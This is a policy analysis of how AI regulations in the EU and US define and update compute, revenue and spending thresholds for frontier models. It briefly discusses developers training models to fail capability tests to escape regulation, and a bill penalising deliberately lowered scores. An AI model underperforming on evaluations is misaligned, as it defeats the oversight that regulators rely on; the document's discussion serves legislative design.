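The company's duties would then cover all its risky activities and extend to its small models, even dozens working together, however little compute was used to train them. The spending test would also let the law deal with dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages the safety systems or a foreign government that steals an important algorithm. Regulators would not have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, since the company could report on all its models at regular intervals. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to financial regulation, where products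 change constantly and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

They expect the dollar figure to need changing less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Generalist legislators can also follow budgets more easily than training methods. That's plausible, but their definition of relevant research depends on an "express or foreseeable aim" of producing something like human reasoning. Somebody has to decide which projects have that aim before accountants can add up the salaries and chip purchases.

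A company might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries so that each stays below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, so a suspicious reorganisation would be easy to notice.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take the risk of under-regulation more seriously. If dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, a rule for giant companies won't cover those developers. They admit they have no very good answer to this, although they think the largest developers would still need special rules. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level ones for now. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their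 comments on a report about frontier AI, they argue that training compute still tracks ability, because a model trained with more of it tends to perform better for any given amount of inference compute.

### Five models under every design

Lawmakers can join two tests with "and", which narrows the law, or with "or", which widens it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares laws and bills up to June 2026, finds that American bills often pair a high compute threshold with a cost or revenue test. Arnold and Bernardo recommend pairing a compute filter with tests of ability.

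An invented example shows how the designs differ. Lawmakers expect the largest run, 10^26 FLOP when the law takes effect, to grow fivefold a year, but it only doubles, reaching 8 × 10^26 in year 3. A dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP at the start, and efficiency gains cut this threefold a year, to 3.7 × 10^24 in year 3. Developers release five models:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Developer's yearly AI research spending | Dangerous? |
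|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship 1, a giant company's best model | Year 0 | 10^26 FLOP | $5 billion | Yes |
| Helpdesk, the same company's customer-service model | Year 1 | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | $6 billion | No |
| Translator, which does little except translate | Year 2 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $100 million | No |
| Upstart, a start-up's efficient general model | Year 3 | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | $50 million | Yes |
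| Flagship 2, the largest model of its time | Year 3 | 8 × 10^26 FLOP | $10 billion | Yes |

The fixed, scheduled and frontier-relative thresholds all start at 10^25 FLOP. The next table shows whether each design covers each model on its release, with "over" and "under" marking the two kinds of error:

| Design | Flagship 1 | Helpdesk | Translator | Upstart | Flagship 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
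| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes (over) | No (under) | Yes |
| Schedule falling threefold a year | Yes | No | Yes (over) | Yes | Yes |
| Schedule rising fivefold a year | Yes | No | No | No (under) | No (under) |
| One-tenth of the largest run | Yes | No | No | No (under) | Yes |
| Score on a valid test of the dangerous ability | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developer spends over $1 billion | Yes | Yes (over) | No | No (under) | Yes |
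| 10^25 FLOP and over $1 billion | Yes | No | No | No (under) | Yes |
| One-tenth of the largest run, or the test score | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The rising schedule does worst. By year 3 it has reached 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, more than any existing model used, so the law covers nobody. A frontier-relative threshold avoids this by following the runs that developers carry out. It still misses Upstart, and it would stop covering Flagship 1 after about three years and four months. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year as expected, Flagship 1 would have dropped out of coverage after only seventeen months, even though it would have been just as dangerous as before.

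The falling schedule covers Upstart but has the drawback of also covering Translator. In practice, there would probably be hundreds of models like Translator by year 3, when the threshold falls to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The test score classifies all five models correctly because the example assumes a valid test and honest developers. If every developer trained its model to fail the test, a law based on the score alone would cover none of the five. Adding "or one-tenth of the largest run" would keep both flagships under the law, but not Upstart. This is a good reason to join a capability test to a compute threshold with "or", even when the test seems reliable.

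Somebody has to test Upstart to find it. If compute is used in the usual way, as a first filter for choosing which models to test, a high threshold would leave Upstart untested. A falling threshold could instead determine which models must be tested, and the test scores could determine which ones face the heavier duties. Translator would then face only one round of testing, but so would hundreds of other harmless models. Heim and Koessler would let regulators revise even a dynamic threshold as they learn which models are risky. If hundreds of tests found no risky models, a regulator with that power could stop the threshold from falling further.

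## How does the EU AI Act update its threshold?

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, with no formula or schedule for updating it. The figure stays the same until the European Commission, the EU's executive, changes it, which doesn't require a new statute. The Commission can also correct the result for individual models, so an outdated figure need not cause many errors. By December 2026 it had apparently not changed the figure, although national governments and outside experts had been asking for a revision for well over a year.

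### Changing the figure for every model

Article 51 of the Act sets out which general-purpose models present "systemic risk" and so carry heavier duties. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The compute figure is therefore only evidence of capability. Benchmarks and other evaluations can also show that a model qualifies, but Article 51 doesn't name any, so a developer whose model is below the figure has little guidance on whether it does.

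The same article requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It does so by delegated act, an EU measure that changes non-essential parts of a law. The Commission decides when a change is necessary and has no deadline.

Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a change, but these can justify either raising or lowering the threshold. The European Commission's published FAQ says the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models, which suggests a rising threshold. But recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), says thresholds should also be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. A threshold that always picks out the newest dozen models would achieve the Commission's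 aim but could still be a poor predictor of capabilities and risk.

The Act is less rigid than a law that allows only the compute figure to change, because Article 51 also lets the Commission "supplement" the benchmarks and indicators. The Commission mentions additional thresholds in its answers, too. It is less clear whether the Commission could drop compute altogether, because a delegated act can't alter the essential elements of a law.

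Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act setting the new figure and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. The act enters into force without an approval vote unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, and if both announce early that they won't object, the act takes effect sooner.

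The objection period lasts at most six months, much less than the four years that American rules took on average in GAO's small sample. At the standard rate of threefold efficiency gains a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.7 in six months and by a factor of 81 in four years. But the Commission also needs time to prepare the act, and the law sets no limit on that.

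The Commission's power runs for five years from August 1, 2024. It then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The Commission has to report on the delegation by about November 2028, nine months before the first five years end. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force would remain valid.

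The Act requires regular reviews too, but none is specifically about the compute threshold. Under Article 112, the Commission has to consider every year whether to amend the list of prohibited practices and the list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. By August 2, 2028, it has to assess whether the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has enough powers and resources. A general review of the Act is due a year later. If the legislature had added the threshold to the yearly assessment, the Commission would already have had to report to Parliament and the Council on whether 10^25 was still the right figure.

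### Correcting the result for one model

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". If the developer can't substantiate this, the Commission must reject the argument, and the model still counts as one with systemic risk.

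This rebuttal suits an unusual model better than an outdated threshold. Suppose that eighty models exceed 10^25 FLOP and sixty of them are unremarkable. Each of the sixty developers can truthfully say that its model is ordinary, but being ordinary is hardly a specific characteristic, and sixty exceptions would be hard to reconcile with the word "exceptionally". Even if the Commission read the article generously, it would have to examine sixty files, when raising the threshold once would have the same effect.

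The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must use the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which it can amend by delegated act. The list in Prighter's *Annex XIII* starts with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. Cost, training time or energy use can serve as a measure of compute. In its published answers, the Commission also mentions evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools.

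Upstart, the efficient start-up model in the earlier example, could therefore face the heavier duties even though its training compute, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, is half the threshold. But the Commission would first have to find the model, because Upstart's developer has to report it only if it has high-impact capabilities. Without a named test score to define those capabilities, the developer could believe in good faith that the model doesn't have them.

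If the Commission has individually designated a model, Article 52 lets the developer ask it to reconsider after six months, provided there are new, detailed and objective reasons. The developer can ask again six months after a refusal. Developers whose models exceeded 10^25 FLOP do not have this right. They can contest the classification when they notify the Commission, but the article has no procedure for reopening the matter once such models have become common, so the obvious remedy for them is a higher threshold.

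### What the Commission has done

In 2025 the Commission accepted that the compute threshold would have to change. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the legal news service Out-Law that developers had probably trained many models above the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The threshold therefore over-regulates some models and under-regulates others. Regnier wanted to adjust it and to add benchmarks and indicators of capability.

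In a document obtained by MLex, a regulatory news service, the French government asked the Commission to urgently review the threshold and the other criteria, and to update the threshold by the time the duties for general-purpose models began. Those duties began on August 2, 2025, with the threshold unchanged. Three days earlier, Bertuzzi (2025) had reported in MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans in September.

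LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an MLex report on an internal note from February 2026, in which the Commission listed its priorities for the year. The Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority but set aside the systemic-risk criteria, and it was unclear whether that meant dropping them for the year. The list began with procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the Commission has since put a draft of these rules out for consultation.

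The threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged an update and tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. The same figure was still in place on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties, and on August 29, when the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes those requests.

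In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep pace with AI. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), she said that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the Commission draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts. The Commission's website still gave the threshold as 10^25 in late November, and no delegated act changing it was publicly known by December 2026. Even if the Commission adopted one that month, it would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, or in June if Parliament or the Council asked for more time.

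In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published a collection of outside studies on general-purpose models. One of them, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), examines reach, which is roughly how widely people use a model. The study doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's views. It concerns the criteria for designating individual models, so it isn't evidence that a new compute threshold is close.

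### Raise the figure, keep it or add other tests?

Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. France's Mistral has already trained a model above the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP, by Epoch AI's count. Lobbyists have proposed a threshold of 10^26, arguing that the current one covers less capable models than legislators intended.

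Raising the threshold tenfold would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24, on Kumar and Manning's median forecast. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and could examine 24 models far more closely than 77.

Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also support both a revised threshold and a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already contains such a mechanism, so they presumably want one that is easier to use.

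None of these people defends 10^25 as the right number, but there is a case for keeping it as an unplanned compromise between the pressures to raise and lower it. Raising it to 10^26 would remove the presumption from all but 2 of the 33 models that Epoch lists above the current threshold, regardless of what they can do. At the threefold yearly rate, a threshold meant to catch a fixed danger should instead have fallen 27-fold between late 2023 and late 2026. A cut that deep would bring in hundreds of models, and neither the governments nor the lobbyists are asking for one.

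Companies also want rules they can plan around, and Bertuzzi's 2026 report treats the review as a test of how the law can adapt while staying predictable. Predictability is a stronger argument against lowering the threshold or adding new criteria than against raising it, because a developer who has prepared for the heavier duties loses little if they turn out not to apply.

Other critics object to relying on compute at all. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, notes that the Act was originally built around a technologically neutral definition of AI systems, which depended on how people use them. Lawmakers added the compute thresholds during the negotiations, after models like ChatGPT had appeared. CERRE considers such one-dimensional thresholds a significant shift away from that neutrality. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) describes how efficient training,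 distillation and reinforcement learning undermine compute as a measure, and considers qualitative criteria and rules for developers as alternatives.

Regnier's combination of an adjusted figure and capability benchmarks looks better than any single change, because moving the figure alone would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. It also takes more work, since someone has to keep the benchmarks current. If the Commission raises the figure first and leaves the criteria for later, it will relieve developers of ordinary large models but rely on individual designation to catch capable small ones.

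### What the legislature changed in eight months

While the review was pending, the EU's legislature amended the Act itself. The Commission published its proposal on November 19, 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026), and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on May 7, 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), entered into force on July 27. The process took a little over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

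The Omnibus mainly postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts were postponed by a year, to August 2, 2028. The Omnibus entered into force six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

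The legislature did not change the compute threshold. In the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments skip Articles 51 to 55, which include the threshold. The legislature did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models either, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. This fits Bertuzzi's report in July 2025, before the proposal came out, that the Commission could revise the threshold by itself and preferred not to tie it to the wider simplification of digital rules. The delegated power may have had the perverse effect of giving the legislature a reason to leave the figure to the Commission.

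A procedure that needs both Parliament and the Council to agree therefore finished before one that only needs neither of them to object. The formal steps can't explain this, because the seventeen months between Bertuzzi's 2025 report and December 2026 are nearly three times the longest objection period. Most of the delay came before the Commission had adopted anything they could object to.

The legislature had a deadline that mattered to many companies, because the high-risk duties would have started to apply on August 2 if it had done nothing. The Commission has no such deadline for the threshold, and the old figure remains in force until it acts. The legislature's task was also easier, since choosing a later date takes no research. To set a new threshold, the Commission must estimate what models of different sizes can do and decide which risks it cares about most.

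The Omnibus came about partly because technical work was slow. Its second recital refers to delays in setting up national authorities and in preparing standards, the technical documents that help companies comply. The legislature could postpone the duties quickly, but it couldn't get the standards finished any sooner.

The Omnibus also tightened the law in the same eight months. It bans AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and recital 10 cites technological and societal developments since the Act's adoption. These harms were already widespread and easy to understand, so legislators were under pressure to act. They face no such pressure over a capable model just below a compute threshold until somebody misuses it.

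A new paragraph in Article 2 requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by August 2, 2027, specifying where existing product laws make some of the high-risk duties unnecessary. The legislature could have set a deadline for the compute threshold too, but Article 51 requires updates only "when necessary". A yearly deadline for deciding on the threshold and publishing reasons would make the Commission explain any decision to keep it at 10^25. It wouldn't guarantee a good number, and the Commission might miss the deadline, as others were late with the standards.

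## How do American laws and bills update their definitions?

California and New York set their compute thresholds at 10^26 operations by statute. Officials there can only recommend that their legislatures change the figure, whereas the European Commission can change its threshold without a new statute. The main bill in Congress would let a federal official raise the figure by regulation, but not lower it.

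### California

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The new law requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but it sets no safety standards of its own.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update its definition of a "large developer" by regulation. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood in July of that year. The bill defined a large developer as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks) with more than 10^26 operations. The Attorney General could have replaced this definition by January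 1, 2027, and every year after that. If the Attorney General did nothing, the figure of 10^26 would have stayed in force.

This power was broad enough that the Attorney General could have dropped compute altogether. But the bill favoured definitions that were simple, that outsiders could verify, and that let a company know before training whether the law would apply to it. Training compute and company spending meet these conditions much better than test scores do.

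The power was also limited, because the new definition had to apply to "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a prompt report to the legislature with a proposal for dealing with them. The Attorney General could therefore have updated the definition as the leading companies changed, but if a dangerous ability became cheap enough for a small developer, only a new statute could have brought that developer under the law.

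The legislature removed the Attorney General's power to update the definitions before passing the bill. The enacted law instead requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and send the legislature recommendations, with the first due by January 1, 2027. The department considers much the same criteria as the Attorney General would have, but the definitions change only if the legislature passes another statute.

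It is unclear why the legislature made this change, so the two explanations here are guesses. The final law also sends incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General, so the change may have been part of a wider transfer of administrative work. Lawmakers may also have disliked letting the official who sues companies under the law decide which companies it covers.

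Another change to the bill made the threshold matter more. Under the July version, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations would have had to report on all its new foundation models, including small ones, although its safety protocol could exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk. The enacted law's main duties apply to "frontier models", which must each exceed 10^26 operations, so they no longer cover a large company's small but capable models.

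### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which lawmakers rewrote in 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it has two tiers. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a detailed safety framework. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the law.

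From January 1, 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any". This clause is broader than California's because the office can propose changes to any part of the law, not only its definitions. For example, it could suggest adding a capability test or setting different duties for small developers. But the Act lists no criteria for these proposals, doesn't specifically require the office to review the threshold, and would allow it to recommend nothing for years.

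Under section 1429, the office can also make binding regulations to implement the Act "as needed". It may consider further reporting requirements, such as the details a company must give after an incident. It probably can't use this section to change the threshold, since the 10^26 figure is in the statute. Section 1429 doesn't specify which companies the office can require to file the additional reports, but regulations must implement the Act, and the Act's duties fall on frontier developers. The office can therefore impose more requirements on companies the Act already covers, but it can't extend the Act to others.

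Regulations may still settle some borderline cases. The Act counts the operations used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". A regulation could explain how to count compute when one company modifies another company's model, which could determine whether a model exceeds 10^26 operations.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which its legislature passed shortly before June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by a data policy think tank, still listed the bill as awaiting the governor's signature that month. According to *A View from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Illinois differs from the other two states mainly in requiring independent third-party audits. The comparison below therefore focuses on California and New York.

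### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) in June as a discussion draft. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains that such a draft is meant to attract comments and that this one has not been formally introduced in Congress.

The draft used the same 10^26 figure as the states but covered only developers with revenue above $50 million in the previous year. A well-funded company with no products to sell could therefore have trained the largest model in the world without becoming a "frontier developer". For updates, the draft relied on advice from the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. By January 1, 2028, and every year afterwards, the director would have issued a report recommending changes to the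 definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The director would have had to consult academics, companies, public bodies and the open-source community, and consider how easily a company could tell whether the law applied to it. The report would also have had to identify any gaps in the director's legal powers.

The draft would have let the Secretary of Commerce make regulations, including on "thresholds" for catastrophic risk, which are the levels of danger that companies use in their own safety frameworks. The Secretary could therefore have changed what a covered company did about a risky model, but not which companies the law covered. Both this power and the duties would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, it would have received two reports on the definitions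 before the law expired.

On July 23, seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its central provisions in the US House of Representatives as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They dropped the revenue condition, so the basic duties apply to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Heavier duties apply to a developer that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion.

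The sponsors also replaced the yearly recommendations with a power to make binding changes. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds through notice-and-comment rulemaking, but could not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the decision with its reasons. A new threshold could take effect no earlier than 180 days after the final rule is published.

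The Under Secretary can only raise the threshold, even if the bill's criteria favor lowering it. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't. The bill lists considerations such as better algorithms, cheaper hardware, training costs and inflation, but better algorithms can also be a reason to lower the threshold. If the Under Secretary found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, the threshold would still have to stay at 10^26.

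The Under Secretary probably cannot lower a threshold. The clause that grants the power to adjust thresholds and the clause on periodic reviews both refer only to increases, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also describes a power to increase them. A lawyer might argue that the duty to "set each threshold" at the best level implies a power to lower it, but the wording of the two clauses makes this argument weak. The Under Secretary may not even be able to reverse a mistaken increase, since that would mean lowering the threshold.

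The bill would let officials release harmless models from regulation without waiting for Congress, but this could still take years. Suppose that just after a review, evidence appeared that most models slightly above 10^26 operations were harmless. The Under Secretary could act at once, but might wait two years for the next review, spend eighteen months on the rulemaking and then have to wait another 180 days. With those delays, the developers of those models would have unnecessary duties for about four years.

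Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the FRONTIER Act flexible for another reason. The Act relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the government, to judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, instead of putting detailed technical standards in the statute. A verifier has to plan how it will keep its tests current, and the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if its methods become obsolete. This is a sensible way to keep the tests up to date, but it applies only to the very largest developers.

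An earlier Senate bill relies on both an official's expertise and a vote in Congress to update its definition. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The Energy Secretary could propose broadening or narrowing the definition of covered systems, but the change would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. In the EU, by contrast, a new threshold takes effect unless legislators object.

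In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* page listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The five texts compare as follows:

| Law or bill | Initial threshold | Who updates it | How often | Legal effect | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
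| SB 53, July 2025 version | 10^26 operations | Attorney General | Yearly, from January 1, 2027 | Binding, but can't add poorer developers or those far behind the frontier | Technology, science and accepted standards; simple, verifiable and knowable before training |
| SB 53, as enacted | 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Department of Technology | Yearly, from January 1, 2027 | Advice to the legislature | Much the same as in the July version |
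| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 | Advice to the governor and legislature | None listed |
| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 operations and revenue above $50 million; above $500 million for heavier duties | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 | Advice to Congress | Technology, science and accepted standards; whether companies can tell that they are covered |
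| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations; revenue and spending tests for heavier duties | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Review at least every two years | Binding, but increases only | Cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and no others |

The case for relying on advice is reasonable. A legislature that receives a specific proposal each year needs to do less research, and voters can see whether it ignored its experts. Legislatures can also move fast when they want to, as New York did when it rewrote the RAISE Act before the law took effect. But California's first report isn't due until January 2027 and New York's until a year later, so nobody yet knows whether either legislature will act on the advice.

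### How preemption could freeze state definitions

A federal statute can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Companies often ask for it to avoid having to follow many different state laws. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), presents the bill as a single national framework. If each state revised its definitions every year, a developer could be a frontier developer in California but not in New York. The two states currently use the same compute figure, so this disagreement is still hypothetical.

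The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states from creating, keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. States could still have regulated what happens after a developer releases a model. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the wording could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers.

That ban would have ended after three years, along with the federal duties, unless Congress renewed it. The state laws would have stayed on the books and would probably have become enforceable again. But the states could not have revised them in the meantime, so a definition from 2025 might have taken effect again around 2030 with the same figure of 10^26.

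The FRONTIER Act has a narrower ban with no expiry date of its own. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for independent audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the ban is aimed at, so despite the word "new", it may also cover laws that states have already passed.

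California's Department of Technology could probably keep writing its yearly report, because the report imposes no obligations on developers. But the legislature could not use the department's advice to extend the law's main duties, disclosure and incident reporting, to more companies. A federal review every two years would take over that role, and it could only lead to a higher threshold.

The ban may also cover more developers than the federal duties do. It protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size, while the duties start at 10^26 operations. If so, a developer below the threshold would have no duties under the federal law, and no state could require it to disclose its catastrophic risks. Each time the federal threshold rose, more developers would be in this position.

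A state could argue that it remains free to require disclosures and audits for models below 10^26 operations. The ban describes both areas in terms of "catastrophic risks", which the FRONTIER Act defines as risks from a frontier developer's frontier model, so a model below the threshold can't present a catastrophic risk in the bill's sense, however dangerous it is. The argument is weaker for incident reports, because that part of the ban covers safety or security incidents involving "an AI model" and uses the phrase "catastrophic harm" instead of the defined term. If a court accepted the argument, states could fill part of the gap below the federal threshold, and each increase in that threshold would let them cover more models. Congress could remove the doubt by stating whether the ban protects developers that the federal duties don't cover.

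### A cheaper copy of last year's frontier

Suppose that in January 2027 a start-up releases a model that performs as well as the best models of a year earlier. Training it took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the older models took 10^26, this is roughly what a year of threefold efficiency gains would allow. In Europe, the model would be at three times the threshold, and the start-up would have to notify the Commission.

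In the United States, it would fall outside all five texts in the table. What it would take to cover it differs:

- **California.** The Department of Technology could recommend a lower threshold, but the legislature would have to pass a statute and the governor would have to sign it. A statute passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028. The July 2025 version would not have been much quicker, because the Attorney General could not have added a developer that was poorly funded or well behind the frontier.
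- **New York.** The legislature could lower the threshold at any time, but the office doesn't have to send its first report until January 2028. The office could not cover the model by regulation.
- **The Great American AI Act draft.** The start-up would have needed more than $50 million in revenue as well as a lower compute threshold. The director's first recommendations would have been due in January 2028, and Congress would then have had to amend the law.
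- **The FRONTIER Act.** Congress would have to amend the law, without any official having a duty to recommend a lower threshold. The Under Secretary could publish evidence that the figure was too high but could not reduce it.

The answer for Illinois would be the same if SB 315 draws its line at 10^26 operations and leaves changes to the legislature.

Even a quick amendment should set the threshold well below 3 × 10^25. If California lowered its threshold in January 2028, another year of threefold gains would by then have cut the compute needed for the same ability to about 10^25. But based on Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026, a threshold of 10^25 would also cover about three times as many models, and legislators might reasonably hesitate to regulate so many to reach a few dangerous ones.

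If a giant company had trained the model, the result would mostly be the same. The company would already be a frontier developer because of its larger models, but it would have to publish risk assessments only for its frontier models, and this one is too small to be one. Only the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have covered this model without an update.

The model could also cross the threshold later. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws add the compute from a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. More than another 7 × 10^25 operations would therefore bring the total above 10^26 and make it a frontier model. If the start-up had distilled the model from a larger one, none of these laws would expressly count the compute that went into the larger model.

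The FRONTIER Act does address such copies in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs, apparently whatever their size. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not a start-up that had copied the model independently.

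## Who should do the technical rewriting?

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary raise its thresholds, while California and New York ask existing departments for advice. The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, went further and wrote a complete bill, for Congress to adopt or borrow from, that would let a new agency rewrite the technical parts of the statute.

### The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill

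The Center for AI Policy published its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024. According to the Center's *Release* (2024), the bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration to regulate risky AI systems. The details of the bill's tiers, permits and staffing rules come from *RTFB*, a section-by-section commentary by the blogger Zvi. The president would appoint the agency's head, the Administrator, with the Senate's consent.

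The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers:

| Tier | Initial definition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Final training run below 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 FLOP, without meeting the test for a higher tier | Register the training plan in advance and test the model every month |
| High concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
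| Extremely high concern | For the agency to write within 12 months | For the agency to write within 30 months |

A developer whose medium-concern model scored 80% on any of the listed benchmarks would have to stop training and report to the agency, because the model would become high-concern. Compute determines which models the developer must test, and the test scores help determine which ones need permits. Deliberately lowering a score to escape scrutiny would be a misdemeanour, though Zvi thinks it should be a felony.

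The 80% threshold would soon be out of date. As AI improved, even ordinary models would score above 80% on the benchmarks, and their developers would all need permits unless somebody replaced the tests.

Section 6 of the Center's legislation lets the Administrator change the statute's technical thresholds through notice-and-comment rulemaking, so that they keep protecting against major security risks as algorithms improve. Its examples are the definitions of a "high-compute AI developer", a "high-performance AI chip" and a "major AI hardware cluster". A Deputy Administrator for Standards would lead a team whose main task would be to follow developments in AI and update the rules.

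The agency would write the criteria for permits and revise them at least once a year. Randomly chosen panels of three officials would use these criteria to score each application, normally within 60 days. The agency would also review the high-concern thresholds by September 1 each year, but only to check whether they were adequate, not whether they were still necessary. The bill lists considerations for the permit criteria but leaves most of the content open. Zvi supports regular updates but would give the new agency more guidance.

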